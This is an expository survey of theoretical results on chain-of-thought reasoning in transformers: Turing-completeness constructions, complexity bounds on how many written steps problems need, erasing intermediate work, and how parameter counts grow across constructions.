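Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved in the 1990s that a recurrent neural network with a fixed number of neurons can simulate any Turing machine. Their network stores the tape in the digits of its internal numbers. In 2020, Satwik Bhattamishra and colleagues proved that transformers can also simulate any Turing machine by imitating such a network. Brösamle and Eckstein point out that this requires precision that grows in proportion to the tape the machine uses. Keeping the tape in the text avoids this proportional growth, because each number only has to identify a position.

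In *Attention is Turing Complete* (2021), Pérez, Barceló and Marinkovic gave the direct simulation that Merrill and Sabharwal later adapted. They had first announced the result in *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* (2019), which also covers the Neural GPU, another architecture. In their transformer, an encoder reads the whole input, and a decoder then generates the output while attending to the encoder's results and its own earlier outputs. They assume hard attention and fractions of unlimited precision.

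Pérez and colleagues also proved that their network needs information about positions. Without it, the output depends only on the proportion of each symbol in the input, so the network gives the same output for ab and aabb. It therefore cannot determine whether the number of a's is even. Merrill and Sabharwal's transformer works without position encodings because each position attends only to the tokens to its left and can count them.

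The slides by Chiang and colleagues explain the older style of lookup. If the head is at cell h and an earlier token wrote to cell g, that token's score is

2hg − g² = h² − (h − g)².

The right cell has the highest score, and any other cell scores at least 1 less, so a bonus of at most ½ can pick out the latest write without causing the wrong cell to be chosen. The gap doesn't shrink as the text grows, but the position encoding has to supply i and i², which grow without limit. Merrill and Sabharwal object that a network with layer normalisation cannot represent such numbers. Their hash keeps all vectors at length 1, but it makes the gaps between scores shrink.

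Other early theorems dealt with particular tasks. In *Towards Revealing the Mystery Behind Chain of Thought* (2023), Guhao Feng and colleagues proved that a transformer of constant size can evaluate arithmetic expressions and solve systems of linear equations, both modulo a prime number, if it writes out the derivation. To give the answer directly, a transformer of fixed depth would need a size that grows faster than any power of the input length, unless TC0 = NC1. Feng and colleagues also covered dynamic programming, which solves a large problem by filling in a table of answers to smaller ones. The model can write the table's entries one by one and look up earlier ones as needed. Merrill and Sabharwal cite the arithmetic result, and their theorem extends the idea from selected tasks to algorithms in general.

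### What the proof assumes

The network in the theorem differs from a deployed language model in its vocabulary, attention, normalisation and precision. Its vocabulary consists of records of one machine's steps rather than words.

Merrill and Sabharwal use hard attention with shared ties, which they call saturated attention. Softmax handles the averages in the proof well, since equal scores produce equal weights. The lookups are harder because softmax gives some weight to every position. Brösamle and Eckstein bound the total difference between softmax and hard weights over n positions by

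2n · e^(−β),

where β is the gap between the highest score and the next one. Multiplying all queries and keys by c makes the gap c² times larger. Any hard-attention network can therefore become a softmax network for texts up to a given length, if c is large enough.

For the hash, c would have to be very large, because neighbouring cells near number 1,000 have scores that differ by only about 5 × 10⁻¹³. To guarantee an error below 1% over 1,000 tokens, the queries and keys would each have to be about five million times larger. The factor also grows with the length of the text, so no single setting of the weights would work for all lengths. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that softmax can simulate most kinds of hard attention with suitable position encodings or other techniques, but that general statement doesn't cover what the conversion requires.

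The proof also assumes strict causal masking, in which a position can attend to earlier tokens but not to itself. The current token's head position always matches the query, so without strict masking the search for the last visit to a cell could return the current token. A tape can also be simulated with ordinary masking, as Chiang and colleagues do by indexing each write by the head's previous position. The automaton construction works with either kind of masking.

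Standard pre-norm transformers normalise the whole vector before each block. The hash requires normalising four chosen entries by themselves, because anything else in the vector would change the result. Merrill and Sabharwal therefore use "projected pre-norm", in which a matrix first selects part of the vector. David Chiang noticed that an earlier version of their paper did not match the standard design, and he showed that k + 1 layers with projected pre-norm can replace one layer that normalises k parts separately.

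Finally, the proof assumes logarithmic precision, and the hash needs many bits even for short texts. In 32-bit floating point, the score of cell 65 for a query of 64 rounds to 1, so the network cannot distinguish the two cells. In 16-bit BF16, this already happens with cells 4 and 5. Distinguishing neighbouring cells near cell one million takes about 80 bits. Brösamle and Eckstein also warn that rounding can break constructions of this type on short texts, even at 32 bits.

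In 2025, Qian Li and Yuyi Wang avoided the need for growing precision by simulating a machine that uses queues instead of tapes. A queue takes in symbols at the rear and releases them at the front. If its length is fixed, the symbol to read is always the same number of tokens back in the text. Attention can find it by distance alone, without tracking a head or comparing cell numbers. But the distances depend on how much memory the run needs, so the position encoding changes with the size of the task.

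Zhou and Lu (2026) adapted this method to softmax attention in *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers*. They make the right position's score at least 256 higher than every other score. Since e⁻²⁵⁶ is too small for the 32-bit format, the computer rounds it to zero, and softmax gives exactly the same weights as hard attention. Their network can also apply its layer several times before writing each token, so one token can cover several steps of the queue machine. The proof assumes the input is already in the network's stored keys and values and does not count the work of putting it there.

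### Softmax attention with binary positions

Brösamle and Eckstein designed their simulation to work with both softmax attention and rounding. Their binary position codes use −1 in place of 0. Two identical codes of r digits have a dot product of r, and each differing digit lowers it by 2. Before scaling, the matching position therefore scores at least 2 higher than any other, even a neighbouring one in a very long text.

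Except briefly inside the feedforward blocks, every number that the hard-attention version of the network computes is −1, 0 or 1. Replacing hard attention with softmax introduces small errors. An extra feedforward block after each attention block rounds every value back to −1, 0 or 1 as long as the error is at most ¼, so errors cannot build up from layer to layer.

Because an average can take too many different values, the transformer can no longer use one to find the head, so it writes out the head positions in binary after every r steps of the machine. Between these records, it adds the recent moves one at a time in successive layers. It finds the latest write to a cell by binary search, which takes about r layers. The paper also includes a program that turns Turing machines into working transformers, and tests of that program on random machines.

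The number of written steps is still proportional to the number of steps the machine takes, but r binary digits can label only 2ʳ positions, so the network's depth and the length of its vectors must grow with the logarithm of the longest run. Brösamle and Eckstein say that BF16 precision would be enough for texts of up to about 10³⁸ tokens. They leave out layer normalisation and argue that the construction could be modified to ignore it.

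### Softmax attention by counting

Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete*, kept the network's size fixed. They built on counting, which softmax does well, rather than making softmax imitate hard attention. Their transformer simulates a counter machine, which has a finite set of states and a few counters in place of a tape. Each rule tests whether certain counters are zero, adds fixed amounts to the counters and moves the machine to another state. Marvin Minsky proved in 1961 that such machines can run any algorithm.

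Each written token names the rule the machine has just applied. To find the value of a counter, the network counts how often each rule appears in the text, multiplies each count by the rule's effect on the counter, and adds the results to the starting value. The order of the tokens does not affect this sum, so the network does not need to find the latest write.

The paper's example tests whether the number of a's in the input is even. It has two rules, "subtract 2" and "accept". The transformer writes "subtract 2" as long as

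(number of a's) − 2 × (number of "subtract 2" tokens)

is positive, and "accept" when the result is zero. With four a's it writes "subtract 2" twice and then "accept". With three a's the value falls from 3 to 1 to −1, neither rule applies, and the transformer rejects the input.

Counting is not enough when the order of the input matters. For example, Jiang and colleagues prove that their counting programs cannot recognise palindromes. They therefore add a relative position encoding, which raises the attention score for certain pairs of positions and lets the transformer store the order of the letters in the length of the text. The encoding is the same for every Turing machine.

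For the input bba, the transformer adds filler tokens until the text has 17 tokens, because 17 is 10001 in binary. The digits after the first zero, 001, show that the third letter is an a. The transformer then writes a marker and continues to 22 tokens. In binary, 22 is 10110, and the digits after the first zero, 110, show that the first two letters are b's. 17 and 22 then become the starting values of two counters. An input of n letters needs at least 2ⁿ⁺¹ tokens for this stage, so with 20 letters the text has more than two million tokens before the simulation begins.

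The simulation can be just as slow. A counter machine has to store a tape as a number, and a tape with s binary cells can require a number n close to 2ˢ. Reading the last cell means testing whether n is even, which takes about n/2 steps with the method from the example. Brösamle and Eckstein therefore estimate that t steps of a Turing machine can take exponentially many written steps. The precision has to grow with the logarithm of the text length, so they put it at O(t) bits. Zhou and Lu list the precision of the same construction as unbounded. The two descriptions differ because the proof gives each weight a fixed number of bits but does not round the values that the network computes.

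The network is also idealised in two ways. Its attention scores include a factor of log n, which lets softmax concentrate on single positions in texts of any length. Some of its hidden units jump from 0 to 1 at a threshold. ReLU units can closely approximate this jump for any given text length, but no single approximation works for every length.

In return, Jiang and colleagues can show that training succeeds under idealised conditions. Their training procedure favours simple transformers and learns to reproduce the written steps on all inputs up to some length. If that length is large enough, the procedure finds a transformer that is correct on inputs of every length, for any task that their counting programs can solve.

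They also trained small models with the Llama architecture on five arithmetic tasks, such as recognising prime numbers and checking products. The training inputs had at most 100 tokens, and the longest test inputs had 201 to 300. When each number was written as a row of identical letters, models without any position encoding were at least 99.7% accurate on the longest inputs. When numbers were written in binary, the models scored 100% with the relative encoding and 0% without it. Each task had its own counter machine, so these experiments do not test whether a model can learn to simulate an arbitrary Turing machine.

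## How many written steps a problem needs

A transformer can simulate t steps of a Turing machine by writing t tokens, so theorists treat the length of the chain of thought as a resource, like running time or memory. They want to know which problems a transformer can solve with a given number of written steps, and how few steps a particular problem needs.

### Limits from running time and memory

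Merrill and Sabharwal write CoT(t(n)) for the class of problems that some transformer can solve with t(n) written steps on inputs of length n. They compare it with two standard classes. TIME(t(n)) contains the problems that a Turing machine can solve in O(t(n)) steps, and SPACE(s(n)) contains those it can solve with O(s(n)) tape cells. With ⊆ for "is contained in", their result is

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n)

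and, ignoring logarithmic factors,

CoT(t(n)) ⊆ TIME(t(n)² + n²).

The lower limit, TIME(t(n)), comes from using the transformer to simulate a Turing machine. The two upper limits come from using a Turing machine to simulate the transformer. To save time, the machine stores the keys and values of all tokens on its tapes. It runs n + t(n) passes, and each pass goes through at most n + t(n) stored pairs. The numbers are short, so handling one pair adds only logarithmic factors. To save memory, the machine instead stores only the written tokens and recomputes everything else for each new one. A single pass can be computed in TC0, so it needs only logarithmic memory, which the machine can reuse for the next pass.

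The lower limit relies on hard attention and the altered normalisation. The upper limits also hold for log-precision transformers without these features.

Merrill and Sabharwal considered the memory limit almost the best possible. John Hopcroft, Wolfgang Paul and Leslie Valiant had shown in the 1970s that a computation of t steps needs only about t / log t cells, and lowering the limit for CoT(t) below that would have required a major advance in complexity theory. Williams (2025) made such an advance. *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space* shows that O(√(t log t)) cells are enough for any t-step computation on a machine with several tapes, because the machine's run can be split into blocks and earlier blocks recomputed instead of storing their results. A much lower memory limit for chains of thought is therefore conceivable, but the theorem doesn't directly give one, because applying it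 to the time limit t² + n² still yields about t + n cells.

### Logarithmic, linear and polynomial chains

A chain of O(log n) tokens adds little computing power. Because of the memory limit, a transformer with such a chain can only solve problems in L, the class of problems solvable with logarithmic memory. Most researchers believe that L does not include directed graph connectivity, the problem of deciding whether a path of arrows leads from one point to another.

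Li and colleagues proved a tighter limit. With logarithmically many steps, the transformer stays within AC0 at constant precision and within TC0 at logarithmic precision. The limit holds because any fixed vocabulary gives only polynomially many chains of that length, so a circuit can check them all in parallel. With two tokens, for example, there are n chains of log₂ n tokens. For each chain, the circuit checks whether the transformer would have written each token after the ones before it. Exactly one chain passes, and the circuit outputs its answer. This fits with Merrill and Sabharwal's remark that they had found no concrete reasoning problem where a logarithmic chain would help.

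A chain of O(n) tokens is enough to recognize every regular language, meaning to answer any yes-or-no question about a string that a finite automaton can answer, and to do anything else a Turing machine does in linear time. Anything a transformer computes with a chain of this length can also be computed in linear memory and in roughly quadratic time. Linear chains therefore cannot handle all context-free languages, which describe nested structures such as program code, unless someone finds a way to parse them in roughly quadratic time. The best general method that Merrill and Sabharwal cite takes as long as multiplying two n × n matrices.

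A transformer can solve directed graph connectivity by depth-first search if it writes n² tokens. If it writes polynomially many, it can solve exactly the problems in P. The upper and lower limits coincide here because the square of a polynomial is also a polynomial. Li and colleagues proved a non-uniform version, in which a transformer can evaluate any circuit with T gates in T written steps. So if the parameters may differ for each input length, a transformer can solve every problem in P/poly with polynomially many steps.

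### A little more length solves more problems

The limits leave a wide gap between t and t², so they don't show that n² steps solve more problems than n steps. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026) proved in November, in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, that n² steps do solve more. For any ε > 0 and any reasonably regular function r(n) ≥ n, the class CoT(r(n)) is strictly smaller than CoT(r(n)^(1+ε)). So some problem can be solved with a chain of n^1.01 tokens but not with one of O(n).

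The usual proof of such a theorem for Turing machines is diagonalisation. The proof defines a problem by running each machine within the time limit on an input chosen for that machine and reversing its answer, so no machine within the limit can solve the problem. This requires a universal machine that can run any other machine from its description. Le and colleagues argue that transformers have no clean equivalent, because it is unclear what it would mean for one transformer to read another's weights and simulate it.

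They start instead from the known inclusions, loosened slightly for simplicity:

CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(t³) ⊆ CoT(t³) ⊆ TIME(t⁹) ⊆ CoT(t⁹).

If CoT(t) and CoT(t⁹) were equal, TIME(t³) and TIME(t⁹) would be equal too, which contradicts the 1965 time hierarchy theorem. So some problems can be solved with n⁹ written steps but not with n. Padding, which makes inputs artificially longer, extends this result to step counts that are closer together.

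Suppose n² steps solved no more problems than n steps, and take any problem that has a chain of n³ tokens. Add about n^1.5 stars to each input. The padded input has length N, about n^1.5, so the chain of n³ tokens is about N² tokens long. By the assumption, the padded problem also has a chain of O(N) tokens. A transformer can therefore solve the original problem by writing the stars itself and then following the shorter chain, which takes O(n^1.5) tokens. That is less than n², so n³ steps would solve no more problems than n² steps, and hence no more than n steps. Repeating the argument raises the exponent to 5 and then to 9, which contradicts the separation already proved.

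The difficult part is building the padding into a transformer. Stars in the text would change the averages that attention computes, so the construction has to keep attention away from them. It also uses position encodings that contain the input length. It is still unknown whether only a logarithmic factor more steps would be enough, and the case of chains shorter than the input is also open.

### When each head reads one position

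The hierarchy theorem guarantees that problems with long minimum chains exist, but it doesn't identify a natural one. Lower bounds on running time could in principle identify one, because a problem that takes n⁶ steps on a Turing machine needs a chain of at least about n³ tokens. But *Reasoning About Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) points out that hardly any specific problem has a proven lower bound above linear time. Researchers have therefore turned to more restrictive models of the transformer.

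*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a model in which every attention head reads exactly one position. But feedforward blocks can compute any function, and each input length can have its own transformer with arbitrary position encodings, as long as the number of layers and heads stays fixed. A lower bound in this model holds for all those designs and doesn't depend on any unproven conjecture.

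The proof fixes a small part of the input to limit how many of the remaining bits the attention heads depend on. For example, a head might check whether all bits are 1 by searching for a 0. Once one bit is fixed at 0, the head can find that bit, and its output no longer depends on the others. Amiri and colleagues show that for any transformer of this kind, one can fix some of the input so that every internal value depends on at most a constant number of the remaining bits.

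Fixing a few more input bits for each written token then determines the whole chain and the answer. If the chain is much shorter than the input, most of the input bits are still unfixed. This is impossible for parity, because the answer stays undecided until every bit is known. Any chain for parity must therefore grow in proportion to the input length, and writing down the running parities is optimal up to a constant factor.

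A problem that a finite automaton can solve either is in AC0 and needs no chain, or needs a chain of at least linear length. Computing the middle digit of the product of two n-digit binary numbers also needs a chain of at least linear length. The school method takes about n² tokens, but Amiri and colleagues used the Fourier transform to construct a chain of about n log n tokens. For the median of n numbers, listing the lower half in order is optimal. For graph reachability, breadth-first search is optimal and takes a number of tokens proportional to the input length, well below the n² of Merrill and Sabharwal's construction.

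Experiments with small transformers gave similar results. On parity with up to 500 bits, models succeeded when they wrote only every second or third running parity, but failed with much shorter chains. On random graphs with 5 to 35 points, models with the full chain were always right, while models without a chain did no better than chance on all but the smallest graphs.

The bounds depend heavily on the assumption that each head reads one position. If heads can instead average over positions with logarithmic precision, a transformer can compute parity without a chain of thought. Amiri and colleagues reply that training rarely finds this solution for long inputs. Parity changes whenever any input bit is flipped, and networks that represent such sensitive functions lie in very sharp minima of the training loss, which gradient descent tends to miss. They leave open whether another realistic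 model allows short chains that training can find.

### When little information crosses a cut

Tomlinson and colleagues limit communication instead of attention. In their model, the bounded attention prefix oracle (BAPO), one can cut the text at any point. The computation after the cut receives only an a-bit summary of the earlier text, computed without access to the text after the cut, and b earlier tokens selected by attention. The transformer has to produce the right next token wherever the cut falls. In the theorems, a and b stay constant as the input grows.

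Parity is easy in this model because the summary can be the parity of everything before the cut. Majority is hard because the summary would have to include the number of ones, which takes about log n bits. Tomlinson and colleagues prove that a chain of linear length is necessary for majority, for reachability, and for a matching problem, which is to decide whether two numbers in a list, added to the last one, give a multiple of m.

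The proof constructs two inputs that have different correct answers but for which the model gives the same answer. There are more than 2^a possible beginnings, so at least two must have the same summary. Both inputs contain the same decoy tokens, which attract the model's attention, so the model writes the same first token for both. With enough decoys, the rest of the chain is also the same, and the final answer is wrong for one of the inputs. The input has room for enough decoys if the chain is short enough.

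This table compares the minimum chain in the two models, up to constant factors.

| Problem | Each head reads one position | Little information crosses a cut |
|---|---|---|
| Parity of n bits | n | No chain needed |
| Majority of n bits | Not covered | Between n and n log n |
| Product of two n-digit numbers | Between n and n log n | Not covered |
| Median of n numbers | n | Not covered |
| Matching in a list of n numbers | Not covered | n |
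| Reachability with V points and E arrows | E log V | Between E and V² |

The upper figures in the last column require a restriction on the summary. If the summary could be any function of the text, the model could solve any problem, even an undecidable one, by copying out the input once. Tomlinson and colleagues therefore require the summary to be computable under the same communication limits.

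Some hard problems have short chains. Suppose each entry in a list gives the position of another entry, and the task is to follow these links k times. If the vocabulary has a token for every position, k tokens are enough. Following √n links in a list of length n therefore takes only √n tokens, although no constant-bandwidth BAPO can do it in one step.

Many short chains are a poor substitute for one long chain. *Let Me Think! (2025)* considers graph problems in which the model must decide which of two points is connected to a third. If TC0 does not contain L, a majority vote over polynomially many chains of constant length does barely better than guessing. The chains can run in parallel, so the vote adds no serial steps.

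### Token use in language models

Tomlinson and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on majority, matching and reachability problems, with input sizes from 5 to 101 and 500 problems of each type at each size. With reasoning disabled or set to its minimum, accuracy quickly fell to the level of guessing. GPT-5.2 with reasoning was almost always right, and its token use grew roughly in proportion to the input size. Gemini wrote 8,000 to 9,000 tokens for the largest majority and matching problems, but still got about a quarter of the majority problems wrong at large sizes. On tasks that are easy in the BAPO model, both LLMs used far fewer tokens, and the number often stopped growing.

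The linear growth is in how much the models wrote, which may be more than they needed. A test with word limits gives better evidence of what they needed. The researchers turned off GPT-5.2's internal reasoning and asked it to reason visibly in exactly 50, 100 or 200 words. On matching and reachability, 50 or 100 words recovered only part of the lost accuracy. At the largest size, 200 words were enough for nearly perfect answers, considerably fewer than the internal reasoning had used. On majority, GPT-5.2 often refused to count the ones step by step or jumped to a wrong total, so a model may not follow a list of steps even when it is short and the steps are easy.

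### Erasing finished work

Many computations need far more steps than memory cells, but an ordinary chain of thought keeps every step, even those the model will never use again. *PENCIL* (Yang, Srebro and colleagues, 2025) lets a transformer erase such work. The model writes one marker when it starts a piece of work, a second before the result and a third after the result. When the third marker appears, a simple program deletes the work and the markers but keeps the result. Pieces of work can be nested, like function calls.

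Yang and colleagues proved that a fixed transformer with this rule can simulate a Turing machine that takes T steps and uses S cells by writing O(T) tokens, with at most O(S) in the text at once. The model simulates the machine for a while, writes a summary of the tape, the head position and the state, and continues from there. The proof uses hard attention with shared ties and position numbers that grow without limit. Brösamle and Eckstein obtained the same two bounds for softmax attention with rounding. Their network's size then grows with the logarithm of the memory instead of the running time.

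A sliding window that drops the oldest tokens can also keep the text short, but it needs a longer chain. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete (2025)* shows that a window of O(S) tokens is enough to simulate a machine with S cells, with up to about S tokens written per machine step. Li and Wang (2025), in *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers*, reduced the number of tokens per step to S^c, where c can be as small as one likes given enough heads and layers. Running the layers L times for each token, as Zhou and Lu do, divides both the window and the chain by L.

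In Yang and colleagues' tests on quantified Boolean formulas with ten variables, erasing cut the longest text from 151,661 tokens to 649. On the 5 × 5 version of Einstein's puzzle, where clues about five houses determine who owns the fish, a model with 25 million parameters was right 97% of the time with erasing and 25% without it. Both versions had a window of 2,048 tokens, and the researchers cut off longer texts. Plain chains for this puzzle could reach 151,192 tokens, so the comparison mainly shows what each method can do in a limited window.

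### A million steps in a thousand cells

Suppose a search tries possible solutions one after another for a million steps, reusing the same 1,000 cells throughout. Each step takes one token, and a summary takes one token per cell. Yang and colleagues have the model summarise whenever the text reaches twice the length of the summary. The model therefore starts each round with a 1,000-token summary, writes 1,000 steps, adds a new 1,000-token summary and deletes everything before it. The search finishes after 1,000 rounds.

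| Method | Tokens written | Most tokens held at once |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 1 million | 1 million |
| Summarise after every step | 1 billion | About 2,000 |
| Summarise when the text has doubled | 2 million | About 3,000 |

Waiting for the text to double before summarizing it adds only one summary token per step. Each new token also attends to about 2,000 earlier tokens on average instead of 500,000. The total number of attention scores therefore falls from about 500 billion to 4.5 billion, even though there are twice as many tokens and each summary must be reprocessed.

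The theorems assume that the network never makes a mistake. To complete a million steps without an error at least half the time, a model could make no more than about 0.7 errors per million steps. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tested twelve language models on puzzles that require an exact sequence of moves. Without tools, accuracy fell below 50% when the shortest solution had between 19 and 31 moves, depending on the model. They attribute this to the architecture, arguing that attention to earlier states becomes less precise as the text grows. However, the small transformers He and colleagues trained to write running products made no errors on lists of 128 shuffles. Attention can therefore support longer exact chains when a model has learned the procedure and doesn't also have to search for the moves.

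### Problems without a short chain

Erasing reduces how much text the model holds at once, but the model still has to write at least as many tokens as before. Some problems need little memory but, as far as anyone knows, an enormous number of steps. The standard example is deciding whether a quantified Boolean formula is true. Such a formula can be treated as a game in which two players take turns setting variables to true or false, and the question is whether the first player can force the formula to come out true. A search can reuse its memory after each line of play, so the text can stay short, but the number of lines of play doubles with every added variable.

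If P differs from PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory, no polynomial-length chain of thought can solve all such games. Tomlinson and colleagues note that NP-hard problems such as 3SAT also cannot be solved with polynomial-length chains unless P = NP.

For some games, the result does not depend on an unproven conjecture. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that deciding who wins from a given chess position on an n × n board takes exponential time. If a transformer with fixed weights could always decide this correctly by writing only polynomially many tokens, it would give a polynomial-time algorithm, whether or not it erased its work. A fixed-weight transformer that always answers correctly must therefore write chains whose length grows faster than every power of n.

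## Where the bits of the algorithm are stored

A longer computation takes more written steps, but not necessarily more weights. In Merrill and Sabharwal's simulation of a Turing machine, the same weights work whether the machine runs for a thousand steps or a billion. Other proofs of nearly the same result use networks that grow with the length of the run, and in some of them the weights outnumber the steps. The sizes differ because a network can store either the machine's rule table, which it applies at every step, or a plan of the whole run, with a separate entry for each step.

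### Parameters in each construction

The table below draws on a comparison by Brösamle and Eckstein. In it, t is the length of the longest run the network must support, and s is the largest number of tape cells the machine uses. "Fixed" means that a quantity may depend on the machine but not on t or s. The other entries omit constant factors.

| Construction | Attention | Parameters | Precision | Written steps |
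|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merrill and Sabharwal | Hard | Fixed | log t | t |
| Yang and colleagues, with erasing | Hard | Fixed | log s | t |
| Li and colleagues | Softmax | t(log t)² | Fixed | t log t |
| Jiang and colleagues | Softmax | Fixed | t | Exponential in t |
| *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* | Hard | Fixed | Fixed | t · s |
| Li and Wang | Hard | Fixed | Fixed | t · s^c, for any chosen c > 0 |
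| Brösamle and Eckstein | Softmax | (log t)³ | log log t | t |
| Brösamle and Eckstein, with summaries | Softmax | (log s)³ | log log s | t |

The precision column refers to the values the network computes as it runs. In every row, each weight needs only a fixed number of bits, so the total number of weight bits grows at the same rate as the number of parameters. Merrill and Sabharwal's network, for example, needs more precision in its calculations for longer runs, but its weights don't change.

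For a run of a million steps, log₂ t is about 20. Ignoring constant factors, t(log t)² is then about 400 million and (log t)³ is about 8,000.

Position encodings explain most of this gap. Brösamle and Eckstein's binary position codes are the same for every machine, so they do not add to the weight bits. Li and colleagues use encodings that differ from problem to problem and contain nearly all of the model's parameters.

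### A circuit in the position encodings

Li and colleagues simulate Boolean circuits instead of Turing machines. They number the inputs and gates so that every gate comes after the ones it depends on. At each step, the transformer writes the output of one gate, 0 or 1. To compute a gate, the transformer needs the gate's type and the numbers a and b of its two inputs. The position encoding of the token just before the gate contains all three, along with that token's own number.

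One attention layer fetches the value x_a by searching for the position with number a, and another fetches x_b. Let c be 0 for a NOT gate and 1 for an AND gate. The feedforward block then computes

ReLU(1 − x_a − c) + ReLU(x_a + x_b + c − 2).

If c is 0, the second term is 0 and the first is 1 − x_a, which is NOT. If c is 1, the first term is 0 and the second is 1 only when both inputs are 1, which is AND. These two types of gate are enough to build any circuit.

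Li and colleagues use a circuit with two inputs and two gates to illustrate this. Gate 3 is the NOT of input 1, and gate 4 is the AND of input 2 and gate 3. The encoding at position 2 contains "NOT, 1" and the encoding at position 3 contains "AND, 2, 3". On the input 01, the transformer writes 1 for gate 3 and then 1 for gate 4, which is the answer.

The lookups are exact even though the network uses softmax, because a position with the wrong number scores so low that its attention weight rounds to zero. Brösamle and Eckstein point out that the same network can therefore fail if its arithmetic becomes more precise.

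The two layers are the same for every circuit of a given size, and the position encodings determine which circuit they run. For a million gates, each gate number takes 20 binary digits and each encoding has 3 × 20 + 6 = 66 entries, so the encodings contain about 66 million numbers, while the matrices of the two layers contain fewer than 100,000. The encodings take up about as much space as a plain list of the gates, since Li and colleagues estimate that writing down a circuit of T gates takes about 3T log T bits, which is 60 million here.

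A network that can run every circuit of this size needs nearly as many bits. The wiring of a circuit need not follow any pattern, and there are too many different functions to tell apart with far fewer bits. The extra storage lets the construction cover all of P/poly, including problems that no algorithm solves.

For an ordinary algorithm, most of this storage is repetition. A circuit can simulate t steps of a Turing machine with about t log t gates, but it needs separate gates for each time the machine applies its rules, and the position encodings list every gate. Li and colleagues also consider transformers whose parameters are generated by a Turing machine from the input length. A short program then determines the millions of numbers in the encodings. With polynomially many written steps, these transformers solve exactly the problems in P.

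### One neuron and its weights

The network that writes the steps can be extremely simple and still need a great many weights. Magen, Joshi and Vardi (2026), in *The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought*, replaced the transformer with a single artificial neuron. It multiplies each earlier value in the text by a weight, adds up the results and applies a fixed function σ:

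next value = σ(w₁ · last value + w₂ · value before last + …).

Magen and colleagues proved that, for several common choices of σ, a neuron of this kind can simulate any circuit whose gates also use σ. These choices include the threshold function, which outputs 1 when the sum is at least zero, and ReLU, which makes the circuit an ordinary neural network. For n inputs and g gates, the neuron needs O(ng + g²) weights and O(g²) written steps.

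The main difficulty is that the neuron has one weight for each distance back in the text and uses the same weights at every step. Suppose three gates write their values at steps 1, 2 and 3. The connections from the first gate to the second and from the second to the third both span a distance of 1, so both would have to use w₁, even if the circuit gives them different weights.

Magen and colleagues therefore space the gates so that no two pairs are the same distance apart. Four gates could write at steps 1, 2, 5 and 7, where the six distances between them are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, so every connection has its own weight. The neuron writes zeros at the steps in between. Mathematicians call such a set of numbers a Sidon set, and Paul Erdős and Pál Turán showed in 1941 how to construct one with g numbers, the largest only about g². The input needs similar spacing, so a simple program that depends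 only on n and g rearranges it before the neuron starts.

An earlier construction by Nirmit Joshi and colleagues needed numbers of weights and steps that grew exponentially with the circuit's depth. In the new construction, neither number depends on depth. Magen and colleagues also proved that any simulation that gives each gate its own step and each connection its own weight needs about g² steps, even if the circuit's gates form a single line.

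The number of weights is about the largest number of connections the circuit can have. Each of the g gates can connect to all n inputs, and each of the g(g − 1)/2 pairs of gates can be connected. The neuron's weights therefore encode the circuit's wiring. A Turing machine that runs for t steps, where t is at least n, needs about t² weights, ignoring logarithmic factors, or a trillion for a million steps. Magen and colleagues state that their results do not establish that a chain of thought compresses parameters.

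Attention allows a much smaller network because it can look up tokens by content. In Merrill and Sabharwal's simulation, the same query and key matrices can connect a token to the previous one at one step and to a token ten thousand places back at the next, depending on where the tape head is. The neuron can only connect positions at distances fixed in advance, so it needs a separate weight for every distance that might matter.

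### Growth with the logarithm of the run

Brösamle and Eckstein's network lies between these extremes. The number of layers and the length of the vectors both grow with log t. A matrix that maps one vector to another has about (log t)² entries, so the layers together have about (log t)³. An earlier construction by Colin Wei and colleagues grows at the same rate, but it feeds whole vectors back into the network instead of tokens.

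In the hard-attention version, every entry of the weight matrices is −1, 0 or 1, so each takes less than 1.6 bits. The softmax version has about twice as many layers because it needs extra blocks to remove errors. Its entries are 0, ±1, ±2 or ±c, where c is a scaling factor that makes attention sharp enough and grows only as (log t)^(3/4). Three bits per entry are enough to encode these seven values, plus a few bits to specify c once.

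The number of parameters grows slowly with the length of the longest run. Doubling that length from one million steps to two million adds about 16% to the parameters, and going from a million steps to a trillion multiplies them by eight. With summaries, a search that takes a million steps in a thousand cells needs about an eighth as many parameters as it does without them, because the number then depends on log s, which is 10, instead of log t, which is 20.

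Longer runs need longer position numbers, so the binary search for the latest write to a cell takes more layers. These layers add parameters but no new information about the machine, because each added layer does the same kind of work as the one before it and the rule table stays the same length.

Brösamle and Eckstein leave open whether a softmax network of this kind has to grow at all, but in their Sudoku experiments deeper models did better on long chains.

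### A fixed number of bits

*Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* proves that a transformer does not need more weight bits for longer inputs. The paper's network has one layer with one attention head and simulates a machine that keeps its memory in a queue.

The queue holds the whole tape, and the machine cycles through it by removing the symbol at the front and adding one at the rear. To change a symbol, it adds a different one from the one it removed. Moving one cell to the left can take almost a full cycle, so a single step of the original machine can require writing up to about s tokens.

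Each token contains a symbol and the machine's current state. The next token depends on the symbol at the front of the queue, which is in the oldest token in a window of s tokens. The position encoding marks that token with a 2, the latest token with a 1 and all others with a 0. Attention selects the token with the highest mark and so retrieves the oldest symbol. The feedforward block then applies the rule table to this symbol and the state in the latest token to produce the new token.

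If the state takes c bits, the vectors need c + 8 entries, so a queue machine with 1,024 states needs vectors of only 18 numbers. The feedforward block contains almost everything specific to the machine.

For a larger memory, only the position encoding changes, because the 2 has to mark a token further back. Brösamle and Eckstein therefore do not regard this type of construction as fully uniform. But the change is to a single number in the encoding's formula, s, which takes 20 bits to specify for a memory of a million cells.

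The paper also proves the converse, that a Turing machine with O(s) cells can simulate any transformer with a fixed number of weight bits and a window of s tokens. A window of s tokens is therefore equivalent to s cells of memory, up to a constant factor. The text serves as the memory, like a Turing machine's tape, and the weights contain the program, like its rule table.

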